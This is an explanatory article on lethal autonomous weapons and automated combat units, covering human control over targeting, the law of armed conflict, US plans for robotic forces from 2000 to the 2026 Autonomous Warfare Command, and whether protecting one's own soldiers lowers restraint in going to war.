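# Lethal autonomous weapons and automated combat units: risk to one's own soldiers, restraint in using force, and human control

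## What autonomous weapons and automated combat units are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People decide where to send it, when to switch it on and what kind of object it may attack, and the machine then picks the particular object and fires. Since 1980, warships have carried guns that can work this way. An automated combat unit is a military formation in which uncrewed machines do work that soldiers would otherwise do under fire, such as scouting, carrying ammunition or assaulting a position. These machines need not be autonomous. Many are remotely operated weapons, meaning that a person at a distance chooses and attacks each target.

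Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, while armies have fielded more and more uncrewed machines. In public debate, people often confuse autonomous weapons with uncrewed machines. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow a single attack.

### One attack, four weapons

In an attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it as an enemy target, track it, decide to attack it, strike it and assess the damage. NATO doctrine for unexpected targets follows nearly this order. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the legal assessment falls mostly at the "decide" step, when staff estimate the harm to civilians, check the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire) and get approval from an authorized person. For attacks that NATO plans well ahead, several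 offices share this work. Analysts build a file on the target, others test the intelligence behind it, a review determines whether the target is lawful, and the force commander approves a ranked list of targets. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

With a remotely operated drone, people perform or direct all six steps. The crew watches the video, recognises the target, keeps the camera on it, fires and checks the result.

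Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported that pilots in Ukraine still flew many drones by hand, while neural networks on board recognised objects and steered the last stretch into the target. The pilot finds and identifies the target and decides whether to strike before the machine takes over tracking and striking for the final seconds, when the radio link is most likely to fail.

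The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects a target. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It flies to an area they have set, searches for radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. If one matches, the Harpy dives at the radar without a person confirming that individual target, though it breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent before impact.

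Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on warships, automates the most functions on the list. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment against incoming missiles and fast aircraft, and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute.

| Step | Remotely operated drone | Drone that guides itself in the last seconds | Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode |
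| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Person | Person | Machine, within an area people set | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person | Machine, using signatures people loaded | Machine, using criteria people set |
| Track | Person | Person, then machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person | People choose the type of target, the machine chooses the target | Machine, unless an operator stops it |
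| Strike | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person, by other means, since the drone is gone | Person, by other means | Machine |

People usually describe human control over these weapons in terms of a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can stop an attack that the weapon started by itself. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. The pilot of a drone that guides itself in the last seconds is still in the loop, because the pilot approved the attack before the machine took over. People are out of the loop when a Harpy dives and nobody can call it back. Supervision is far more common. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that human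 operators watch almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

These labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, the newer Phalanx has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun fires. The same gun can therefore run with its crew in the loop or on it. Sari cites a similar position from Rafael, which makes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. Rafael holds that users should decide, in their own rules of engagement, whether the bomb may attack a second target when it cannot find its assigned one.

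The loop also leaves out what people did before launch, which can be most of the decision. Harpy's users have already judged that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, loaded the signatures and set how close a match must be. A hostile radar emission is very nearly what makes the object a target, so little judgement is left to the machine. A weapon that searches by camera for self-propelled artillery leaves people equally far out of the loop but has much more room for error. It matches shapes that its software has learned to associate with artillery, and, as Sari points out, its reliability depends on how well those shapes stand in for the features that matter in law.

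### Why states define "autonomous" differently

The US Defense Department and the ICRC define autonomous weapons in almost the same way, as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC includes Phalanx-type guns and some loitering munitions, and it regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked.

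Others define autonomous weapons differently. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the Geneva meetings that Phalanx could detect a target from parameters its controller had specified, but could not detect and select one by its own reasoning. Sari excludes mines because a mine reacts to whatever steps on it without comparing it with anything. Homing missiles are also hard to classify. A missile that a pilot fires at one known radar, and that uses its seeker only to hit more accurately, does not select its target. If the same seeker can accept any radar of that type within a wide area, the missile starts to resemble a Harpy.

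Much of the argument in Geneva has been over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify, select and engage" a target or only "select and engage" it. Under the longer wording, a government could argue that its weapon falls outside the definition because engineers identified the targets when they programmed the target profile. Drafters largely closed this loophole by adding that a weapon is not exempt just because a human chose the category of target. Negotiators also disagreed about the word "lethal", since a weapon that destroys radars may kill nobody. One 2025 draft, described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, linked the word to the capacity to cause death but still covered uses that only damage objects. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to the September 2026 working definition. According to the chair, in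 an automatic United Nations transcript, that definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

Whether old defensive systems count as autonomous weapons matters because the US Navy and more than twenty other navies and forces have adopted Phalanx. If Phalanx counts, autonomous weapons have been in service for over four decades, and few states would sign a total ban because they would have to give up the guns that protect their ships. States could easily accept a ban limited to machines that reason for themselves, since they own almost none, but it would not cover the Harpy. The ICRC proposes a broad definition with different rules for different weapons. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. That seems the better approach. It also includes the old systems, which show that militaries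 have been willing to trust such weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians.

### Removing danger and removing decisions

A state that wants to keep its soldiers out of danger needs only remote control. The crew of a remotely operated drone can sit well behind the front, or on another continent, and still make every decision about the attack. Once they are out of range, autonomy adds nothing to their safety. A weapon can also operate autonomously while the people using it remain in danger. Phalanx can fire without a human decision, but the sailors it protects are on board the ship under attack.

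| | Soldiers exposed | Soldiers out of danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People choose each target** | Infantry, crewed tanks | Remotely operated drones |
| **Machine chooses each target** | Phalanx on a crewed ship | Harpy |

Jamming is a large part of why armies that adopt remotely controlled weapons come under pressure to move to autonomous ones. A remotely operated drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can cut by flooding the frequency with noise. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that two jamming zones over Kyiv stop Shahed attack drones that rely on GPS or radio, but that autonomous ones still strike the city.

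"Autonomous" can mean several things in such reports. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russia's Geran drones find their way by comparing the ground below with stored images. Their navigation is autonomous, but a person may still have chosen the target before launch. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported in December that some other Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, so those designs meet the definition.

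An army can counter jamming without making its drones autonomous. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam and keeps the pilot in charge. Such drones rose from about a fifth of those it uses to 70 percent (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). But the cable's length limits how far the drone can fly, and the cable doesn't ease a shortage of operators. If every drone needs a trained pilot for its whole flight, an army can fly no more drones at once than it has pilots. A weapon that searches and attacks by itself removes that limit, so an army short of people has a reason to want autonomy even where nobody is jamming its drones.

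### The law on going to war and the law on fighting it

International law treats the question of when a state may use force against another separately from how the parties may fight once a conflict has begun. Under the UN Charter, the main lawful grounds for using force are self-defence against an armed attack and authorisation by the Security Council. Once a conflict has begun, international humanitarian law applies equally to both sides, whoever started it. A state acting in lawful self-defence can therefore still carry out unlawful attacks, and attacking only military targets does not make an aggressor's war lawful. Autonomous weapons raise issues in both areas, though the Geneva talks deal almost entirely with how wars are fought.

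Distinction and proportionality are two rules of humanitarian law that come up constantly. Distinction is the duty to attack only enemy fighters and military objects, never civilians or their homes. It includes doing everything feasible to check what the target is, though states differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual requires that a person or object be more likely than not a lawful target, whereas France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Proportionality means that even when the target is known to be military, an attacker must hold off if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

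Legal review takes place before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges member states to examine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, insisted in September 2026 that each state should carry out reviews according to its own obligations. Autonomy makes review harder because reviewers can test a weapon only as it is at the time. The ICRC warns that if machine learning changes how a weapon functions after activation, users may be unable to predict or limit its effects, which could make the weapon inherently unlawful.

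Proportionality is the hardest rule for autonomous weapons to satisfy. Suppose a Harpy detects a hostile radar on the roof of an apartment block. It can recognise the radar by its signature, but it can't tell from the signature who lives in the building. The ICRC says commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make while it is active, which they can do only if they limit it to a small area and a short time. Sari doubts that anyone can finish that judgement in advance, because neither the harm nor the advantage is knowable until the weapon has selected a particular target. That leaves three options. The weapon can send what it detects to a person, which slows it down and requires a radio link. Its makers can automate the judgement, which Sari considers beyond current systems. Or they can program it to break off whenever civilians might be at risk, and accept that it will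 often fail to attack and may not return. The disagreement hardly matters over open sea, but it determines whether the weapon is usable in a city.

Under these rules, what counts as a "feasible" check depends partly on the risk to the attacker's own forces, which Norwegian and New Zealand military manuals both let commanders weigh. A patrol under fire cannot stay to find out who is in a building, but an expendable machine can. It seems to follow that an army that sends machines should be legally expected to do more checking.

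The first of two questions that recur below is whether lower risk to one's own forces reduces restraint, which includes whether armies would use the extra safety that way. Restraint here means holding back from force, either in starting a conflict or in conducting attacks within it, and the answer may differ between the two. Leaders who expect none of their own soldiers to die may choose war for smaller gains. Their threshold for using force could fall in this way even if their machines' attacks were carefully limited.

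The second question is what people must still control. An officer who approves a strike within seconds, using information nobody could check in that time, is in the loop but may control very little. Many governments and campaigners therefore call for "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force as well as formally approve it. Wars without autonomous weapons can provide evidence on risk, since remotely operated drones and high-flying bombers also reduce the danger to their crews. Evidence on control can come from crewed missile batteries, even though their soldiers were in danger the whole time.

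## The US goal of a part-robotic army by 2020

For more than two decades the United States has been trying to replace soldiers with machines where they would come under fire. This ambition became associated with the claim that 30 percent of the US Army would be robotic by 2020. The Army got nowhere near that share and may never have set it as a goal. Congress did set a similar goal, with a deadline and a legal definition, and a team of military planners explained why they wanted such machines. Their reasons bear directly on whether a country becomes more willing to fight when its soldiers are safer.

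### Where the 30 percent figure came from

The 30 percent figure goes back to *Military use of robots increases*, a press release from Washington University in St. Louis in August 2008. It profiled Bill Smart, an assistant professor of computer science, and his doctoral student Doug Few, who were working on better ways for people to control robots. According to the release, the two men reported that "the military goal" was for robotic forces to make up about 30 percent of the Army by about 2020. Elsewhere the release presented this as a prediction and put the share at "as much as" 30 percent. By 5 August, a UPI news story, *U.S. military use of robots increases* (2008), had described it as an Army plan.

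Neither text mentions an Army document, programme or official. Smart and Few may have heard the number from somebody in the military, but it can't be traced past them. UPI's story draws on the same two men, so it isn't independent evidence.

It is also unclear whether the 30 percent referred to soldiers, vehicles or units. Smart explained that by "robot" the military meant everything from self-driving trucks upwards. If the figure referred to vehicles, the Army could have reached it largely with driverless supply trucks, without arming any robots.

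All the Army's robots at the time were remotely operated, and Smart thought armed ones should stay that way, with a person to "hit the button". The forecast was therefore not about autonomous weapons.

### What Congress asked for in 2000

The official goal predates the press release. Section 220 of the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*, which became law on 30 October 2000, set a goal for one-third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and one-third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress reserved $100 million for demonstrations run jointly by the armed services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. It also required a report with cost estimates up to 2030. The targets were only "a goal", with no penalty in the section for missing them.

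Under the definitions at the end of the section, an uncrewed machine could be autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, so the armed forces could have met both targets without any autonomous weapons. The definitions also required that troops be able to deploy the machine, give it a new task, recover it and deploy it again. That excludes weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, such as the Harpy or the one-way attack drones that Russia and Ukraine now use in large numbers.

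"Ground combat vehicles" meant only vehicles that the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, a programme to equip a future force with a new family of vehicles. Tanks and troop carriers already in service did not count. Congress was therefore asking for one-third of a fleet that did not yet exist to be robotic, rather than one-third of the whole Army.

The aircraft target also covered a specific fleet, made up of two stealth types, the F-117 and the B-2, and at least 30 uncrewed aircraft that could get through working enemy air defences. The Predator and Reaper, the armed drones that became familiar after 2001, would not have counted because they are slow and easy for such defences to shoot down. By 2010 the Air Force had retired the F-117 and had no uncrewed bomber to fly beside the B-2.

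The 30 percent figure could plausibly have come from the law, if somebody rounded a third down, extended the deadline by five years and widened "ground combat vehicles" to "the Army". This is an inference, since neither the release nor UPI's story mentions the law. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, made a similar slip in 2020, when it described the goal in the 2000 law as 30 percent of all Army vehicles without a driver within 15 years, changing both the fraction and the fleet.

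| Where the figure appears | Share | Of what | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 220, aircraft | One-third | Deep-strike aircraft | 2010 |
| Section 220, vehicles | One-third | Ground combat vehicles bought through Future Combat Systems | 2015 |
| Washington University in St. Louis, 2008 | About 30 percent | The Army | About 2020 |
| UPI, 2008 | 30 percent | The Army's forces | 2020 |
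| FedScoop, 2020, on the law of 2000 | 30 percent | All Army vehicles | 15 years after 2000 |

### Why planners wanted machines

Congress did not explain in Section 220 why it wanted uncrewed vehicles. The fullest explanation from inside the military at that time comes from Project Alpha, a group at US Joint Forces Command in Virginia that quickly assessed new ideas and passed them on to decision makers. In 2003 it studied "tactical autonomous combatants", a term that covered supply vehicles and scout aircraft as well as armed robots. Its report, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, suggested that networked autonomous robots might be the norm by 2025. The Pentagon had no dedicated policy on autonomy in weapons until it issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012.

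Gordon Johnson, who led the study, explained his reasoning in *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics specialists. His strategic argument was that enemies could exploit one of the country's biggest weaknesses, that "we loathe the loss of human life", by killing a few Americans every day until people at home called for the troops to return. If the United States lost only machines, or exposed fewer people to danger, it could endure that kind of conflict for longer. Johnson was treating what researchers call casualty aversion, the reluctance of the public or its leaders to accept deaths among their own forces, as a problem that machines could solve.

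He also expected commanders to fight differently. Normally, he said, no commander would send an infantry platoon against a machine-gun nest unless the mission was extremely important and there was no alternative. The same commander might well send machines to pin the defenders down while other forces came in from another side. In an opening assault, a commander could sacrifice every machine to weaken the enemy before any people arrived, and would learn enough to decide whether to send soldiers at all.

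Two further differences made large numbers of machines attractive. Military planners generally assume that a unit can no longer fight effectively once it has lost about 35 percent of its strength, but machines can keep fighting until the last one is destroyed. And when a soldier is hit, perhaps four or five others stop fighting to save that person, which isn't necessary for a machine.

The argument about public opinion concerns restraint in how long a country keeps fighting, while the one about the machine-gun nest concerns restraint in which attacks a commander orders during a battle. Johnson came closest to the question of starting a war when he discussed Taiwan. He said there was some doubt about whether the United States would send forces to defend the island, and that the option of sending machines would remove it. If China believed that, it might never attack, and a greater American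 readiness to use force would have prevented a war. But the same readiness could also bring the United States into a war that it would otherwise have stayed out of. This second possibility later became central to critics' argument that autonomous weapons make war easier to start by putting fewer of a country's own soldiers at risk.

Johnson's weakest assumption was his guess that opponents would think twice before giving up "blood and guts" to kill machines. An enemy who wants to wear down American public opinion could instead attack the soldiers who repair the machines, allied troops or civilians. Project Alpha's director, Russ Richards, expected all countries to have such machines eventually, and he found it "scary" to imagine an opponent willing to fight until everything was destroyed. Once both sides can fight that way, the side that can build replacements faster can keep fighting longer.

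One of Johnson's examples shows how protecting one's own soldiers can endanger other people. He described a system that would locate a gunshot in a city to within one metre and return fire within a fraction of a second, so that anyone who shot at American forces would die. At that speed nobody could check who had fired or who was standing nearby. An expendable machine could wait for such a check, but this one was meant to fire sooner. His proposal for checkpoints in Iraq, where machines would screen cars before they reached the soldiers, could make drivers safer too. A checkpoint with no soldier in danger has less reason to open fire on a driver who fails to stop, though Johnson presented the proposal only as a way to reduce American casualties.

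The claim that machines would make a long war easier to bear is usually an objection to them. Johnson's account is valuable because it shows one of their advocates offering that claim as a selling point. None of this is evidence of how leaders behave, because Johnson was promoting an idea and wanted the Pentagon to create an office for it.

Johnson also said the machines would be worth having only if they served national security at least as well as people did, took people out of danger, and saved money. He added that the benefit would shrink if soldiers had to maintain the machines in dangerous places. The Army's later projects ran into trouble mostly with taking people out of danger and saving money.

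### What the Army got

The ground robots that went to Iraq and Afghanistan were mostly small machines for dealing with bombs. The Army had 162 of them there in 2004. Ten years later it had more than 7,000 robots deployed overseas, according to Army News Service's *Smarter Ground Robots Partnering with Soldiers* (2014), and some carried weapons or sensors for chemical and nuclear material. Over the same decade, more than 2,200 Talons, tracked robots that weigh about as much as a light adult, were used in combat. The Army also spent $35 million on about 300 smaller robots, nicknamed Devil Pups, that fit in a rucksack. The largest machine, the M160, weighs six tons and clears minefields.

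The active Army had about half a million soldiers. If each of the 7,000 robots counted as one member of the force, robots would have made up little more than 1 percent of it.

The bomb-disposal robots saved lives without making any particular attack easier, since removing a roadside bomb is not a use of force against anyone. Few recalled looking at a wrecked Packbot, a small robot that its manufacturer kept on display, and realising that otherwise "it would have been some kid". But Johnson's argument about staying power still applies, because fewer deaths from roadside bombs make an occupation easier to continue, whether or not the robots are armed.

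The Army never fielded the larger machines. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the crewed vehicles of Future Combat Systems because he doubted that their design reflected what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon then ended the programme. Read literally, the 2015 target was one-third of a fleet that would no longer be built, so it lost its meaning.

Officials kept treating the target as if it covered ground combat vehicles in general. As the deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, acknowledged that the service would fall well short. In Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, she called the one-third goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. She said uncrewed vehicles were useful for certain missions, such as neutralising roadside bombs.

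By 2014, Army planners were discussing much later dates. Vergun (2014), in *Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say*, reported on a seminar of officers and scientists. Colonel Chris Cross summed up the scientists' view by saying it was hard to imagine a fight in 2035 without "some type of unmanned combat platform". That remark is hard to reconcile with a plan to make the army 30 percent robotic within six years. The reasons for using robots had also shifted. General Robert Cone, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, wanted to know which jobs in a brigade machines could take over as the number of soldiers fell. He wanted to maintain the Army's strength with fewer people, which is a separate aim from keeping those people safe.

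In 2020 the Army was still buying experimental vehicles. That January it announced orders for eight prototypes of a Robotic Combat Vehicle, four from QinetiQ and four from Textron, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). In August the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the effort was not yet a formal acquisition programme. The experiments were meant to find out whether such a programme was feasible.

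The Army had planned three versions. The light one would weigh up to 10 tons, and the Army accepted that it would lose some in combat. The medium one, at up to 20 tons, was meant to survive more often. The heavy one, at up to 30 tons, was meant to survive as well as a crewed vehicle and to destroy any known enemy armour. All three were to scout for and escort crewed vehicles, deterring ambushes and guarding the flanks.

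The operators were to control the robots remotely from other armoured vehicles in the same formation. The robots would have moved soldiers back from the most exposed positions, but a commander who ordered the formation forward would still have been risking a crew, unlike one using a drone flown from another continent.

The Army then narrowed the programme, putting the light version first in 2023 and replacing the three versions with a single design on a common chassis in 2024. Four companies competed to build it, and the first unit was to receive its vehicles in the 2028 financial year. In May 2025 the Army stopped development before choosing a winner. It said it still wanted robotic combat vehicles but did not want to depend on one supplier and "pay almost $3 million per copy".

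The price of nearly $3 million each undermined the original idea, which was that Johnson's commander would send machines where no infantry could go because losing them hardly mattered. That August the Army asked industry for something cheaper. By December it had also dropped the autonomy software it had developed itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said he did not want to create the same thing again for aircraft.

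### Why flying machines advanced faster

While the ground programmes struggled, drones became ordinary equipment. Vergun reported that by January 2014 Apache helicopter crews in Afghanistan were already working in teams with uncrewed aircraft, and that a general thought the drones might replace people in some cases. Much of the difference arises because ground vehicles meet more obstacles than aircraft do.

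A drone flying at a few thousand metres has almost nothing to collide with. Its autopilot has to hold height, speed and direction, which it can do with satellite navigation and a few simple sensors. If the radio link fails, the aircraft can circle or fly home. Its pilot can work with a picture that arrives a second late because very little changes in that time.

A vehicle moving across country meets an obstacle every few metres. Its software has to distinguish a shadow from a puddle or a ditch, and a bush that will bend from one with a rock behind it. One mistake can leave the vehicle stuck or on its side. A remote driver can make these judgements instead, but needs a clear and nearly instant picture. Hills and buildings block the radio signal that carries it. A vehicle that loses the signal usually has to stop, possibly within reach of the enemy.

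Civilian self-driving cars solved only part of this. Shyu pointed out in 2014 that they did well on clearly marked roads with digital maps, whereas Army units must cross deserts, jungles, rocky hillsides and cities, in snow or extreme heat. The enemy may also jam their signals or capture them. Cities are especially hard because the software learns from examples, and urban fighting keeps producing situations that the examples did not include. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told FedScoop that technical problems were particularly serious on the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Lowrance of the Army's AI Task Force agreed that the problem was "not solved", and said that collecting and labelling the examples was very expensive.

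Four years later, progress was still disappointing. After the Army tested off-road driving software in June 2024, one official said industry was "nowhere near where people think". AI has improved a great deal since then, so these judgements are more useful for explaining the delay than for predicting the next few years.

Until the software improves, ground robots also free fewer soldiers than you would expect from their numbers. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that people still had to watch the road and take over when an automated vehicle could not handle a situation. Konaev objected that automation moves the mental work to someone else. A commander who no longer has to supervise every truck passes that job to more junior soldiers, who already have plenty to do under fire.

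Uncrewed aircraft came before ground robots, so the United States gained long experience of attacking from the air without risking a crew, but almost none of attacking with a robotic ground force. The country missed its goal of a part-robotic army, so the evidence on whether such an army would have fought more wars has to come mostly from air power.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the first mixed platoons

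The United States is now trying again, on a larger scale. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a command for robotic warfare under a four-star general in its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robotic and autonomous equipment throughout the armed forces. He said that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that adapts quickly, rather than for any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants the people who operate the machines to work directly with the engineers and companies that build them. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in October that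 each service will set up its own subordinate command.

The new command will bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and deal with many remotely controlled machines, so "autonomous" is a loose label here.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that set the timetable for the command. The temporary team building the command had until 4 December to send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on new career fields in robotics. It has until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January to nominate a commander. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. In case that is delayed, the memo notes that the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

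The memo's mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed machines quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Saving soldiers' lives is not part of that mission. In 2003 Johnson had listed cost as a condition that robots must meet, but his main argument for them concerned casualties. The two aims support each other in practice, because commanders can afford to lose machines in place of soldiers only if the machines are cheap.

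The command's most immediate problem is funding. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that its start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In the spring, the Pentagon had also counted on reconciliation to fund a related organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It requested $54.6 billion for the group for the 2027 financial year, up from $225.9 million in 2026. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget, and the other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Pentagon made this request months before Hegseth announced the command, so the $54.6 billion is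 not the command's own budget.

The bet has gone badly so far. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option after the midterm elections in November. Later that month Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, said that Congress was "out of time" to pass one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The House's spending bill contains $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*). If Congress settles on that amount, the group will receive less than 2 percent of what the Pentagon requested, though still more than four times its 2026 budget.

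The Army has been planning units much closer to what Project Alpha imagined. According to The Washington Times (2025), it intended in March 2025 to field its first "human-machine integrated formation" platoons by 2027. These are automated combat units in the sense used here, with one version for armoured forces and another for infantry. Robots would go ahead to clear obstacles, deal with explosives and meet the enemy first. Some officers call this principle "no blood through first contact", and it is close to Johnson's plan for the machine-gun nest.

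The plan soon became uncertain. In the autumn of 2025 the Army hired AeroVironment to supply planning and control software for these formations. By December Miller could not say whether that contract or the related ones would survive, and the Army's acquisition chief was to decide during 2026 which parts to keep. In October 2026 the Army announced an autonomous warfare command of its own and ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief*. Under the 2025 design, soldiers would follow the machines into the same fight, so a leader who sent in such a platoon would still have to expect that some soldiers might die.

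## The argument that safer soldiers make war easier

Gordon Johnson recommended military robots partly because they would help the United States stay in wars that its public might otherwise want to leave. Many philosophers and political scientists expect the same effect and fear that a country will fight more often once it no longer expects its own soldiers to die.

The idea goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who argued in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) that wars would become rarer if they required the consent of the citizens who must fight and pay for them. Those citizens would also have to repair the damage and live with the debt, so they would think hard before starting "such a dreadful gamble". A monarch who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties during a war, so he can start one for petty reasons.

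Kant was comparing constitutions, but his reasoning also applies to weapons. In a republic with an army of machines, citizens would still decide on war but no longer fight it, so they would be closer to the monarch's position. They would still pay taxes, and Kant thought money mattered too. He wanted to forbid states to borrow for their foreign affairs because credit gave rulers an "easy way of engaging in war". In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives*, he also argued that a state uses its citizens' property as well as their lives when it makes war, and therefore needs their agreement each time. This argument for consent applies better to an army of machines, because taxpayers would still be buying them.

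### The premises

The modern argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders who are deciding whether to use force weigh the deaths they expect among their own forces.
2. Uncrewed machines reduce those deaths.
3. The other costs of using force do not rise enough to make up the difference.
4. Leaders will therefore choose force in some conflicts where they would otherwise have held back.

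This is only a prediction. Anyone who wants to restrict the machines because of it also needs a moral premise:

5. Most of these extra uses of force will do more harm than good.

The first premise can hold even if leaders lack compassion, since those who only fear losing an election also weigh their own soldiers' deaths. The argument also applies to remotely operated drones, so it doesn't depend on autonomy.

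### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a leader uses force whenever the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. The loss has two parts: deaths among the leader's own forces, and everything else, such as money, sanctions and lost allies. The table scores the gains and losses of five possible conflicts in points, which represent how much the leader cares about each. Assume for now that machines reduce the loss from deaths among the leader's own forces by 80 percent and change nothing else.

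| Conflict | Expected gain | Own deaths | Other costs | Total with soldiers | Total with machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repel an invasion | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60: fight | 28: fight |
| Stop a massacre abroad | 25 | 20 | 10 | 30: hold back | 14: fight |
| Seize a disputed island | 35 | 25 | 20 | 45: hold back | 25: fight |
| Raid militants abroad | 12 | 10 | 5 | 15: hold back | 7: fight |
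| Conquer a harmless neighbour | 10 | 5 | 60 | 65: hold back | 61: hold back |

The leader would send soldiers only to repel the invasion, but would also send machines to stop the massacre, seize the island and raid the militants. Machines don't change the decision about the invasion, which the leader would have fought anyway, or about the neighbour, where deaths were never the main obstacle. They change it only in conflicts where the deaths of the leader's own soldiers would have been just enough to tip the decision against fighting.

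The result depends on premise 3, that other costs stay the same. If buying and running the machines added 5 points to each conflict, the raids would cost 12 for a gain of 12, and the leader would no longer order them. Such machines can be expensive, as the US Army found with its robotic combat vehicle.

Opponents will also respond. Suppose the island's owner buys its own machines, which makes the war longer and adds 15 points to its cost. The total rises to 40, more than the island is worth, and the leader holds back. The militants can't match the machines, so they bomb civilians in the leader's country instead. That adds 10 points, and the raids now cost 17 for a gain of 12. The regime carrying out the massacre has few ways to retaliate. If it adds only 3 points, the intervention costs 17 for a gain of 25 and is the only one of the three new wars that still goes ahead.

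This works only if the leader expects the response. A leader who expects no bombings will order the raids expecting a loss of 7, and the country will lose 17. The bombings may also come years later, when somebody else is in office.

The island's owner can make the same calculation about attacking first. Suppose it wants to take a port worth 20 points but would lose 15 points in deaths and 10 in other losses. With machines, the total falls from 25 to 13. The first leader's machines would have to add at least 7 points to those losses to keep the port safe. Both sides may choose not to attack if machines turn out to be better at defending than attacking, but if they are better at attacking, each side gains a new reason to start a war.

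### Democracies and the price of war

Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig, two German political scientists, made the fullest case that safer soldiers make war easier for democracies in particular. In *Killer drones* (2012), they first noted that 24 of the 34 countries listed as owning medium or heavy uncrewed aircraft in 2011 were democracies. Wealth explains part of that. They attributed the rest to democracies wanting weapons that are cheap, keep their own troops alive, and are precise enough to satisfy the law, all of which drones seemed to offer.

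They also read Kant more carefully than his optimistic followers had. He said that citizens would be cautious about war, which means that they would weigh the decision and sometimes agree to fight if they expected to lose less. On this reading, the concern for life that makes a democracy reluctant to fight also leads it to buy weapons that remove the reluctance. Leaders then support missions that they would have rejected if more of their soldiers had been at risk.

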